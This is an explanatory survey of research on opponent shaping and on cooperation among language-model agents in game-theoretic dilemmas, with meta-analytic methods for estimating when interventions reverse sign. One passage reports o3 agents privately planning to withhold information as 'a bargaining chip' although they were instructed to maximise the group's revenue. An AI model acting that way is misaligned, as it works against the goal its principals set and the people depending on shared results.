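In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player A learns a policy of cooperating only after player B has cooperated. B then earns more by cooperating, so B's next update makes it more cooperative. If both players do this, they can learn *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected.

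The same paper introduces the Tandem game, in which LOLA does worse than ordinary learning. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and choose how hard to pedal, x and y. Their payoffs are

- first rider: 2x − (x + y)²
- second rider: 2y − (x + y)².

Each rider likes to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their efforts, x and y, don't cancel out. An ordinary learner stops adjusting at x + y = 1, where a little more effort would bring no further gain. The riders' total payoff is then 2 − 2 = 0.

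A LOLA agent reasons that if it pedals harder, the other rider will learn to pedal less. Both agents do this, so both pedal too hard. With a learning rate of α (the size of each update), they stop at

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

At α = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the total payoff is 2 × 4/3 − 2 × 16/9 = −8/9, or −4/9 for each agent. The simulations gave the same average. The loss shrinks as the learning rate falls, but it occurs at every rate for which LOLA converges (below 0.25). Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, because each agent acts as if the other will give way.

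Compared with ordinary learning, the same intervention clearly raises welfare in one game and lowers it in the other. The loss follows from the algebra.

Letcher and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), in which agents try less to influence the other player when doing so would pull them both away from a stable outcome. SOS agents still learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and their average payoff in Tandem returned to 0.

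But developers may have no incentive to adopt the remedy. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) matched LOLA against SOS in Tandem and found that LOLA exploits SOS. The choice of learning algorithm is then itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each developer does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA.

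SOS can also fail badly in Chicken. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) used a version in which each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. They varied the *look-ahead rate*, which is how fast a shaping agent assumes the other player is learning. At high rates, agents using SOS or the original, approximate form of LOLA crashed, while agents using an exact form of LOLA swerved, so the crashes depended on how the agents calculated the other player's response.

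Willi and colleagues did not include ordinary learners in the Chicken test. Given the payoffs, swerving is the better choice unless the other driver swerves more than 99% of the time, so two ordinary learners that start by swerving about half the time would probably both learn to swerve more. Crashing is almost certainly a worse outcome than ordinary learners would have reached.

Lowering the look-ahead rate to avoid crashes in Chicken can prevent cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. At low rates, every method that Willi and colleagues tested on that game learned to defect, and LOLA and SOS learned tit-for-tat only at high rates. A developer who tuned a shaping agent on the Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore choose a high rate, and some methods crash in Chicken at such rates.

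Hutter found a similar contrast between two games when agents used opponent shaping, in which each agent predicts how the other will respond to it. These agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners always defected. In Chicken, each tried to make the other swerve, and sometimes both went straight.

One possible cause of arrogance is that a LOLA agent assumes the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Willi and colleagues tested this with COLA, a method in which each agent correctly anticipates the other's attempt to shape it. COLA agents swerved in Chicken, but in Tandem they still moved away from the outcome that ordinary learners reach, so the false assumption cannot be the whole explanation.

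More recent work has extended shaping to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that in a repeated Stag Hunt, 90% of training runs without a shaping agent ended with both players hunting hare, and that shaping can overcome such coordination failures. The Stag Hunt favours shaping because both players want the same outcome, whereas in Chicken each player wants the other to yield.

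Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a computer search to find a learning rule instead of designing one by hand. The new rule uses only the agent's own experience, whereas many earlier methods require access to the other player's policy or payoffs. During the search, the agents played 40% of their games with copies of themselves, 40% with ordinary learners, and the rest with players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

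The rule had the highest average score in a tournament covering the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Matching Pennies and a game about collecting coins. It also came first when each entrant played against a copy of itself. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the pair's average payoff during training.

The tournament covers more games than the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a learning rule can have the best average across games and still do worse than ordinary learning in one of them. Testing whether the effect of shaping changes sign between games requires comparing pairs of shaping agents with pairs of ordinary learners in each game separately, at the same learning rate.

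## Language model agents: added mechanisms, reasoning and lessons

A fine directly lowers a trained agent's reward, whereas a language model reads about the fine in its prompt and has to infer how it affects its choice. An intervention can therefore fail because the model misinterprets the game, as well as because cooperating isn't in its interest.

Cobben and colleagues tested whether models understood the games separately from how they played them. Gemini 3 Flash named the type of game correctly 97% of the time and found the equilibrium 88% of the time. Two copies of it cooperated in 18% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, named the game correctly 11% of the time and found the equilibrium 16% of the time, yet two copies of it cooperated in 77% of the same scenarios. Llama's cooperation can hardly be a response to the incentives, so changing the incentives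 may not affect it in the expected way.

Superficial features of the text also matter. When two models had to pick the same option without communicating, shuffling the order of the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, because some models had been relying on picking the first one. A model may also fail to act on its own reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o work out that one action was best whatever the others did, and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable".

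### Four mechanisms with the same guarantee

A *cooperation mechanism* is a rule added to a game so that even selfish players can sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues compare four kinds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they use, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Each mechanism can make cooperation worthwhile:

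- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If each threatens to defect forever after a betrayal, a defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round. With four more rounds expected on average, defecting doesn't pay.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partner has behaved. A player who defects against a partner in good standing loses their own good standing, and later partners defect against them.
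- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Someone who refuses to delegate can then get at most 1 instead of 2.
- **Contracts.** Players can sign an agreement that a defector pays a cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating with a defector gives 0 + 2 = 2, so cooperating is best in both cases.

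The same logic works in other games. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any equilibrium of a game and any outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the preferred outcome. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that another round is likely enough. Reputation also needs detailed records, including whom a partner's past partners had faced, because otherwise players can't tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. With simple records the guarantee is weaker, and the equilibrium may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out.

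The mechanisms are therefore nearly equal under the theorem. But the theorem proves only that cooperation can be stable once everyone expects it. Universal defection also remains stable, so the players still have to find the cooperative equilibrium.

To see whether language models find it, the researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. Every combination of models played every game three times. The models also wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves, then voted on one another's proposals.

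Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers used a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, and they added a Stag Hunt as a check. The public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides, without seeing this choice, whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly until both charge 2.

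| Average payoff | No mechanism | Repetition | Simple reputation | Detailed reputation | Mediation | Contracts | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.10 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 2 |
| Public goods game | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 4.00 | 4.13 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4.56 | 9.31 | 8.00 | 6.55 | 8.83 | 8.67 | 10 |
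| **Four dilemmas, rescaled** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.70** | **0.80** | **1** |
| Stag Hunt | 3.67 | 4.79 | 4.96 | 4.89 | 4.71 | 4.33 | 5 |

In the rescaled row, universal defection counts as 0 and universal cooperation as 1 in each dilemma before averaging. Contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain, while detailed reputation achieved only 23%.

Much of the difference comes from how hard the mechanisms are to use. One well-written contract is enough for a whole group, and players accepted the winning contract at high rates. Mediation scored lower because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Reputation requires each player to judge a stranger's record, and the models did this badly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

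### Where mechanisms did nothing or did harm

Detailed reputation did worse than simple reputation on average, although theory predicts it should do better. About two thirds of the gap comes from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers also varied the length of the visible record and the chance of another round. Across these five settings, detailed records did better in two, worse in two and about the same in one, so it is too early to conclude that extra detail is harmful in general.

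The models also cooperated more under simple reputation when another round was less likely. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good reputation is worth less when a player is less likely to have a chance to use it.

In the Stag Hunt, the ranking of mechanisms nearly reversed, with reputation first and contracts last. Under contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged 3.53, close to the 3.25 and 3.56 they averaged with no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Players in the Stag Hunt need only reassurance that their partner will hunt stag. The partner's record of doing so provides this directly, whereas a contract requires the model to recalculate the whole payoff matrix.

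None of this is a sign reversal yet, because contracts still raised the average payoff in the Stag Hunt. The only group averages below the result with no mechanism are for the two kinds of reputation in the Traveler's Dilemma (2.12 and 2.07, against 2.19), and both differences are within the margin of error.

The results for individual models include more losses. Counting the Stag Hunt, there are 150 combinations of game, mechanism and model. In 17 of them, the model earned less than it did without a mechanism, and 15 of those involve reputation. Most of the losses are small. The clearest is for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, which earned 0.95 in the public goods game with detailed reputation and 1.03 without it. The same mechanism raised its payoff in the trust game from 4.17 to 6.51.

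This looks like a sign reversal for Gemini, and the loss is large compared with the reported margins. But each result comes from three repetitions, and picking the most striking of 150 comparisons exaggerates the effect. The group's average payoff in that public goods game still rose slightly, because Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o earned more while Gemini earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. A company that deployed Gemini and a regulator who cared about all the players could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same game.

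Contracts can redistribute even more, since they move payoffs between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Claude's result varied so much between repetitions that its true average could easily be higher than what it earned without contracts.

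### Five interventions in high-stakes stories

The crashes in Chicken described at the start come from a benchmark of 1,535 scenarios in which an adviser to a government, company or hospital must choose between two actions. Cobben and colleagues based the scenarios on six games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, a game of picking the same option, a version of that game in which the players prefer different options (Battle of the Sexes), and a game with no conflict. Two copies of the same model advised the two sides. Across 15 models, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. Averages ranged from 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes to 100% in the game without conflict.

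The researchers then added one of five short passages to each story and tested six models. The average share of best outcomes started at 62%, and all five passages raised it, by between 3 percentage points for contracts and 31 for a mediator. But in Chicken, messages and contracts caused the extra crashes.

The wording of the passages helps to explain which ones backfired. Each mentions the cooperative action, but some describe what the other side will do and others concern what the model itself should do:

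| Added passage | What the model reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side intends to cooperate | Beliefs about the other side |
| Contract | The other side is legally bound to cooperate | Beliefs about the other side |
| Mediator | A respected expert recommends that you cooperate | Advice about your own action |
| Penalties | You will pay heavily if you do not cooperate | Your own payoffs |
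| Payments | The other side will pay you to cooperate | Your own payoffs |

The first two passages work through beliefs, like the reassurance analysed earlier, so their effect depends on the game. Penalties and payments make cooperating more attractive to the player who chooses, so they should promote it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Cobben and colleagues report backfiring only for the first two passages.

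The average gain from contracts was small because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Chicken makes up a quarter of the scenarios, and contracts raised the crash rate there by 32 points. If each additional crash replaced a good outcome, the crashes lowered the overall average by about 8 points. Contracts must then have raised the share of best outcomes in the other games by about 14 points to produce an average gain of 3.

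In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, a mediator acts for the players and can withhold cooperation from anyone who refuses to delegate. Here, the mediator only gives advice, and it always recommends the action that leads to the best joint outcome. A selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has no reason to follow that advice, so the mediator's 31-point gain seems to measure how readily models take an expert's recommendation. That could be useful, but it depends on the mediator recommending the right action, and a bad recommendation might be just as persuasive.

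The scores also leave out losses caused by the interventions. They are based on which outcome the models chose in the original game, so a penalty actually imposed on a player would not lower the intervention's score.

### Capability and reasoning

Replacing one model with another is also an intervention, and companies do it often when they upgrade their agents. Cobben and colleagues' scores show that an upgrade can help in one game and hurt in another. The table gives the change in the share of scenarios in which two copies of a model reached the best joint outcome.

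| Change of model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5 Mini | 49% → 66% | 66% → 89% | 64% → 39% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 44% → 59% | 89% → 91% | 55% → 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus to Gemini 3 Flash | 98% → 18% | 92% → 91% | 70% → 85% |

If the scenarios are treated as independent, all the changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are more than four times their standard errors. These sign reversals on a single outcome are among the best supported in research on language models. They show that a model has no general level of cooperativeness across games.

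GPT-5.2 seems to fail in the Stag Hunt because it is too cautious. Its two copies both chose the safe option in about 42% of scenarios, compared with 21% for GPT-5.1. A more careful model might refrain from exploiting a rival in the Prisoner's Dilemma but also refuse to risk hunting stag. This is only a guess, because successive models differ in many ways.

Reasoning is easier to isolate because developers can switch it on or off in some models. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues confirmed that reasoning models defect in one-shot dilemmas, but found that newer models without reasoning do too. Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas. The researchers speculate that developers now train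 all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would teach models without reasoning to defect too.

GPT-4o's generosity did not help it use the mechanisms. With a mediator, it scored 0.24 on the rescaled measure, while Gemini scored 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without. Greater capability seems to reduce cooperation in a one-shot dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, and to increase it once a mechanism makes cooperating the better choice. Results from the one-shot games alone would suggest that more capable models are worse for society, while results with good contracts would suggest the opposite.

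Language models can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect players would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, general capability was almost unrelated to performance on these tasks.

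To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version the system made all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully.

| Share of perfect performance | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
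| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

The last column shows that o3 could do the work when others shared their information. Its failures came mostly from withholding its own. About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it for bargaining, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote any such notes.

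The difference between o3 and o3-mini is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. When the system made requests automatically, both models performed equally badly. In ordinary play, o3-mini had answered 95% of requests, so it was not simply unwilling to share. Perhaps its agents shared readily in return for favours they had requested themselves, and automatic requests disrupted this exchange. Both are also reasoning models, so we can learn little about reasoning itself by comparing them.

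In the same game, automating the requests helped Claude and Gemini but hurt o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. A small bonus for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output but made little difference to models that already shared. Hiding the other agents' earnings, the public messages and each agent's own earlier notes raised output in seven of the eight models, but lowered it by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that strong cooperators use public information to coordinate. Because they hid all three things together, it is hard to tell which one's removal lowered Claude's output.

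### Habits, prompts and goals

Developers can also try to make agents cooperative in general, by giving them a prosocial prompt or fine-tuning them (training them further) on moral choices. But the agent may learn to take the cooperative action whether or not it helps anyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game that exposes this habit.

Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with probability p. A fair share is 20 units per player. The expected payoff per player is then:

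| Risk p | Nobody contributes | Everyone pays a fair share | Effect of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 | −16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 | +16 |

If a prompt gets a group of free-riders to contribute their fair share, the cooperation rate rises by the same amount in every row, but welfare falls when the risk is below one half and rises when it is above. In the other games in this section, full cooperation is never worse for the group than full defection, so this problem could not appear in them.

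Most of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested did not adjust their contributions to the risk. Four contributed close to a fair share at every risk level above zero, and four also contributed when the risk was zero and the money was lost. When asked separately, several correctly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

The original instructions called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group must reach its target. Replacing this with neutral language changed little. What did change behaviour at zero risk was a sentence telling each agent that only its own final payoff mattered:

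| Average contribution at zero risk | Neutral wording | Selfish goal added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Telling Claude agents to be selfish made their groups much richer because it stopped them from wasting money. When the danger was real, agents given this instruction still contributed. At a risk of 90%, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna each contributed about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna also adjusted to the degree of risk, cutting its contribution to 7.7 units when the risk was 10%.

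A smaller change to the prompt, removing two hints at an equal split, may have raised payoffs when risk was high and lowered them when it was low. Without the hints, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Its groups then reached the target, which they had almost always missed because most agents contributed nothing in the last round. If contributions were similar at high and low risk, the expected payoff fell from about 19 to 5 at a risk of 10% and rose from about 2 to 5 at a risk of 90%.

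Huynh and colleagues used only one phrasing of the selfish goal and did not try the opposite instruction, to maximise the group's payoff. That instruction would be worth testing because an agent that understood it should contribute nothing when the risk is low, so the test could distinguish concern for the group from a habit of contributing.

A cooperative agent's results also depend on its partners, so tests that pair a model only with itself would miss both the losses and the gains from mixing models. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, the more cooperative a model was with its own copy, the more it lost from pairing with others. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome 21 percentage points less often with other models than with itself, and 44 points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Averaged over all models, mixing lowered the share of best outcomes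 by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma but raised it by 6 in Battle of the Sexes, where two copies of a model tend to each choose their own preferred option.

A single unreliable partner can also make a group fail. In the collective-risk game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their fair share, which left no margin when Qwen skipped its last contribution, as it usually did. Groups of Grok 4.20 agents could still succeed with Qwen because they contributed far more than necessary. The excess was wasted when all the agents were Grok, but one Grok agent could rescue five Qwen agents that would otherwise have failed.

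### Lessons carried from one game to another

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, the source of the Stag Hunt messages described earlier, also tested whether agents could learn to cooperate from experience in simple games, as people partly do. Lessons from short dilemmas lowered the agents' payoffs by 27.4% in the ten-round public goods game with punishment.

This is likely because the lessons were correct in the games where the agents learned them. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, or in the last round of a short game, defecting earns a higher payoff and trusting others is a mistake. An agent that records this as general advice will start a longer game expecting others to defect, and so defect itself. Other agents with the same lessons will then take its defection as confirmation.

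To test this explanation fairly, the control group should receive neutral lessons of similar length, because extra text can affect a model's play regardless of its content, as unrelated sentences did in the cheap-talk experiments. It would also help to compare lessons from different games. If pessimism is the cause, lessons from a Stag Hunt in which everyone succeeded should raise payoffs in the public goods game, though the same optimistic lessons could cause crashes in Chicken.

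### Keeping the models that earn most

Users will tend to switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of their six models and repeatedly increasing the shares of those with higher payoffs. Without any mechanism, this competition drove out the remaining cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the average payoff fell from 1.10 to 1.00. In the Stag Hunt, it produced full cooperation and raised the average payoff from 3.67 to the maximum of 5.00, because agents that hunted hare earned less than those that hunted stag.

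Adding a mechanism reversed the effect in the social dilemmas. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same competition raised the rescaled payoff to between 0.99 and 1.00. The payoff rose most with repetition, from 0.59. This suggests that good rules become more effective as users abandon the models that handle them badly.

The outcome also depends on whom each model competes with. In the collective-risk game, an agent that contributes less than the others in its group always earns more than they do, unless a catastrophe is certain and wipes out everyone. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that all played in one group, imitation of high earners favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute the least. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed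 groups, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose own groups always reached the target. At low risk, imitation favoured Qwen in both populations.

These simulations use payoffs from real games between the models, but the winner could change if imitation was weak or if one of the five models was missing. Huynh and colleagues also cite Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), who let the prompts evolve. The prompts collapsed into defection when they spread according to how well individual agents did, but stayed prosocial when they spread according to how well whole groups did.

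## Estimating how often an effect changes sign

Most experiments so far compared only a few games. That can be enough to prove that an effect changes sign, but anyone who wants to use an intervention in a new environment also needs to know how often this happens. Researchers can estimate this by treating the environments they test as a sample from a larger population.

### A model of effects that vary

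In a *random-effects model*, the effect that a researcher observes in one environment has three parts:

observed effect = μ + deviation of the environment + sampling noise.

Here μ is the average true effect over all environments in the population. The deviation is this environment's true effect minus μ. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is τ, the between-environment spread. The sampling noise arises because each environment has a limited number of participants or runs.

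If μ is positive, the true effect is negative wherever a negative deviation is larger than μ. When the deviations follow a normal distribution, the share of environments with a negative effect is

Φ(−μ/τ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an average effect of μ = 0.10:

| Spread τ | Range of the middle 95% of true effects | Share of environments with a negative effect |
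|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 16% |
| 0.20 | −0.29 to 0.49 | 31% |

A narrow confidence interval around μ doesn't rule out reversals. Suppose researchers test 400 environments with almost no sampling noise and find an average effect of 0.10, with τ also 0.10. The standard error of the average is 0.10/√400 = 0.005, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.11. The average effect is almost certainly positive, yet the intervention has a negative effect in 16% of environments. Testing more environments narrows the interval but doesn't change τ.

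A *prediction interval* is more useful here because it gives the range in which the true effect in the next environment will probably lie. In this example it runs from about −0.10 to 0.30. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* recommends it to medical researchers for the same reason.

The formula relies heavily on the assumption that effects are normally distributed, which may be a poor fit for social dilemmas. Reassurance, for example, tends to help in the Stag Hunt and do harm in Chicken, so its effects could form two separate groups. Suppose the effect is 0.30 in half of all environments and −0.10 in the other half. Then μ is 0.10, τ is 0.20, and the formula estimates that the effect is negative in 31% of environments, when the true share is 50%. If the effect is instead about 0.15 in 95% of environments and about −0.77 in the other 5%, μ and τ are the same, so the formula still gives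 31%, although the true share is 5%.

Estimates of very small shares are especially doubtful because they depend on the extreme tail of the assumed distribution. *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations*, a medical analysis that uses a similar formula, applies it only when there are at least ten studies and the estimated share is between 15% and 85%.

### Measuring the variation

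*Cochran's Q* tests whether estimates from different environments differ by more than sampling noise would explain. Each estimate Tᵢ gets a weight wᵢ equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error, and

Q = Σ wᵢ(Tᵢ − T̄)²,

where T̄ is the weighted average. If n environments all have the same true effect, Q should be about n − 1, its degrees of freedom. The excess, as a share of the total, is

I² = (Q − (n − 1)) / Q,

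or zero if this is negative.

Alsobay and colleagues report Q = 30.29 on 19 degrees of freedom for the 20 settings in the second wave of the large punishment experiment. I² is therefore (30.29 − 19)/30.29 = 37%, which means that roughly 37% of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between settings and the rest is noise. (A table in their supplement gives 47%, which doesn't fit their formula.) With only 20 settings, this percentage is very uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about zero to 63%.

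I² depends on how precise the estimates are as well as on τ. If every estimate has the same standard error σ, I² is about τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ fixed at 0.10, I² is 20% when σ is 0.20, 50% when σ is 0.10 and 80% when σ is 0.05. If μ is 0.10, the share of reversals is 16% in all three cases.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008), using 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated what would happen if every trial had been 4, 16 or 64 times as large. I² rose from 19% to 29%, 85% and 96%, while the estimate of τ² varied between 0.008 and 0.028 without rising systematically.

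I² also contains no information about μ. A value of 90% can mean that an intervention helps everywhere by different amounts, or that it helps in some environments and harms in others. Estimating the share of reversals requires both μ and τ, and published work often omits τ. According to *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, only 26% of the meta-analyses in its sample reported τ or τ².

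Rücker and colleagues give a common formula for estimating it:

τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ),

or zero if this is negative. Alsobay and colleagues published an effect and a standard error for each of the 20 clusters of similar settings in their first wave, which is enough to apply it. The result is a τ of about 0.07 around a weighted average of −0.03, on the scale where full cooperation is 1. Under the normal model, punishment would then raise efficiency in about a third of clusters.

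That figure is sensitive to the value of μ. The weighting favours precise estimates, so the clusters with the biggest losses, which were among the noisiest, counted for less. If μ is instead set to −0.09, the simple difference between all games with and without punishment, the share falls to about a tenth. Each cluster also averages several settings, which can hide reversals within it.

### The best and worst of twenty

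The model also shows how much the range of 20 estimates exaggerates the range of true effects. In the second wave of the punishment experiment, the standard error for a single setting was roughly 0.1. If all 20 settings had the same true effect, their estimates would still span about 0.37 on average from lowest to highest. If the true τ were 0.07, the estimates would span about 0.46 and the true effects only about 0.26. The actual estimates ran from −0.32 to +0.18, a span of 0.50.

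One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before counting how many lie above or below zero. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1*, which compares effects between countries, multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by

√(τ² / (τ² + squared standard error)).

This adjustment changes noisy estimates the most. For the clusters in the first wave, it reduces the largest gain from 0.25 to about 0.17 and the largest loss from 0.34 to about 0.12. After the adjustment, 4 of the 20 clusters (20%) have a positive effect. This share is calculated without assuming a normal distribution, and it falls between the two shares calculated above.

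### A test for opposite signs

A significant Q shows that effects vary, but they could all still have the same sign. In 1985 Gail and Simon proposed a test for effects of opposite sign. It divides each estimate by its standard error and squares the result, then sums the squares separately for positive and negative estimates. The smaller sum is the test statistic. If an intervention never does harm, any negative estimates are only noise, and the sum of their squares should be small.

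Held's code in *R/gailSimon.R* comes with an example of four effects:

| Effect | Standard error | (Effect / standard error)² |
|---|---|---|
| +0.163 | 0.079 | 4.28 |
| −0.114 | 0.069 | 2.74 |
| −0.047 | 0.061 | 0.59 |
| −0.151 | 0.055 | 7.62 |

The positive sum is 4.28 and the negative sum is 10.9, so the statistic is 4.28. For k environments, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives the p-value as a weighted average of chi-squared probabilities. The weight on the probability with h degrees of freedom is the chance of exactly h heads in k − 1 coin tosses. With four environments, the calculation is

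3/8 × 0.039 + 3/8 × 0.118 + 1/8 × 0.233 = 0.09.

The positive effect would be significant on its own, with a p-value of 0.04. The test is stricter because the estimated effect in one of four environments can easily fall on the other side of zero by chance. With only two environments, the p-value is half the two-sided p-value of the weaker effect, so both effects have to be convincing individually.

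The test gives sums of 13.3 and 16.2 for the 20 punishment clusters, with a p-value of about 0.20. This result is weak evidence against reversals, because the test often misses them. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes tests of this type as "not very powerful".

The one cluster with a clear gain is better evidence of a reversal, because the average effect in the same wave was negative (p = 0.005). An average can't be negative unless at least one effect in it is, although the harm is spread over many clusters and no single cluster proves it.

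### How much effects vary in studies of people

The best evidence on typical values of τ comes from experiments that test one hypothesis in many ways. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. In one, participants could lie about how many puzzles they had solved, and some earned a bonus for beating a rival. In another, participants decided how much to give to charity after a task that some of them did as a contest.

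On average, competition made behaviour less moral by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). The spread of effects across designs, τ, was 0.169, almost twice the average effect. Under the normal model, competition would make behaviour more moral in about 31% of designs. This share ranges from 20% to 44% as the average moves across its confidence interval with τ held fixed. Nine individual designs had an effect with a p-value below 0.05, seven negative and two positive.

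Some of the spread may come from unequal dropout. In four designs, the share of people who quit differed noticeably between the competition and control groups. Adjusting for these designs lowers τ to 0.153 but also brings the average closer to zero, so the estimated share of reversals is still about a third.

A larger sample would not have made any single design a reliable estimate of the overall effect of competition. The average design had a standard error of 0.108, but its uncertainty as an estimate of the overall effect was √(0.108² + 0.169²) = 0.20. With an unlimited number of participants, that uncertainty would still have been 0.169.

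Huber and colleagues could explain little of the variation in results between designs. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality explained almost none of it, and three features of the designs, such as whether moral behaviour meant giving or honesty, explained 6%. A study that varies features systematically, as the punishment experiment did, is more likely to reveal the cause.

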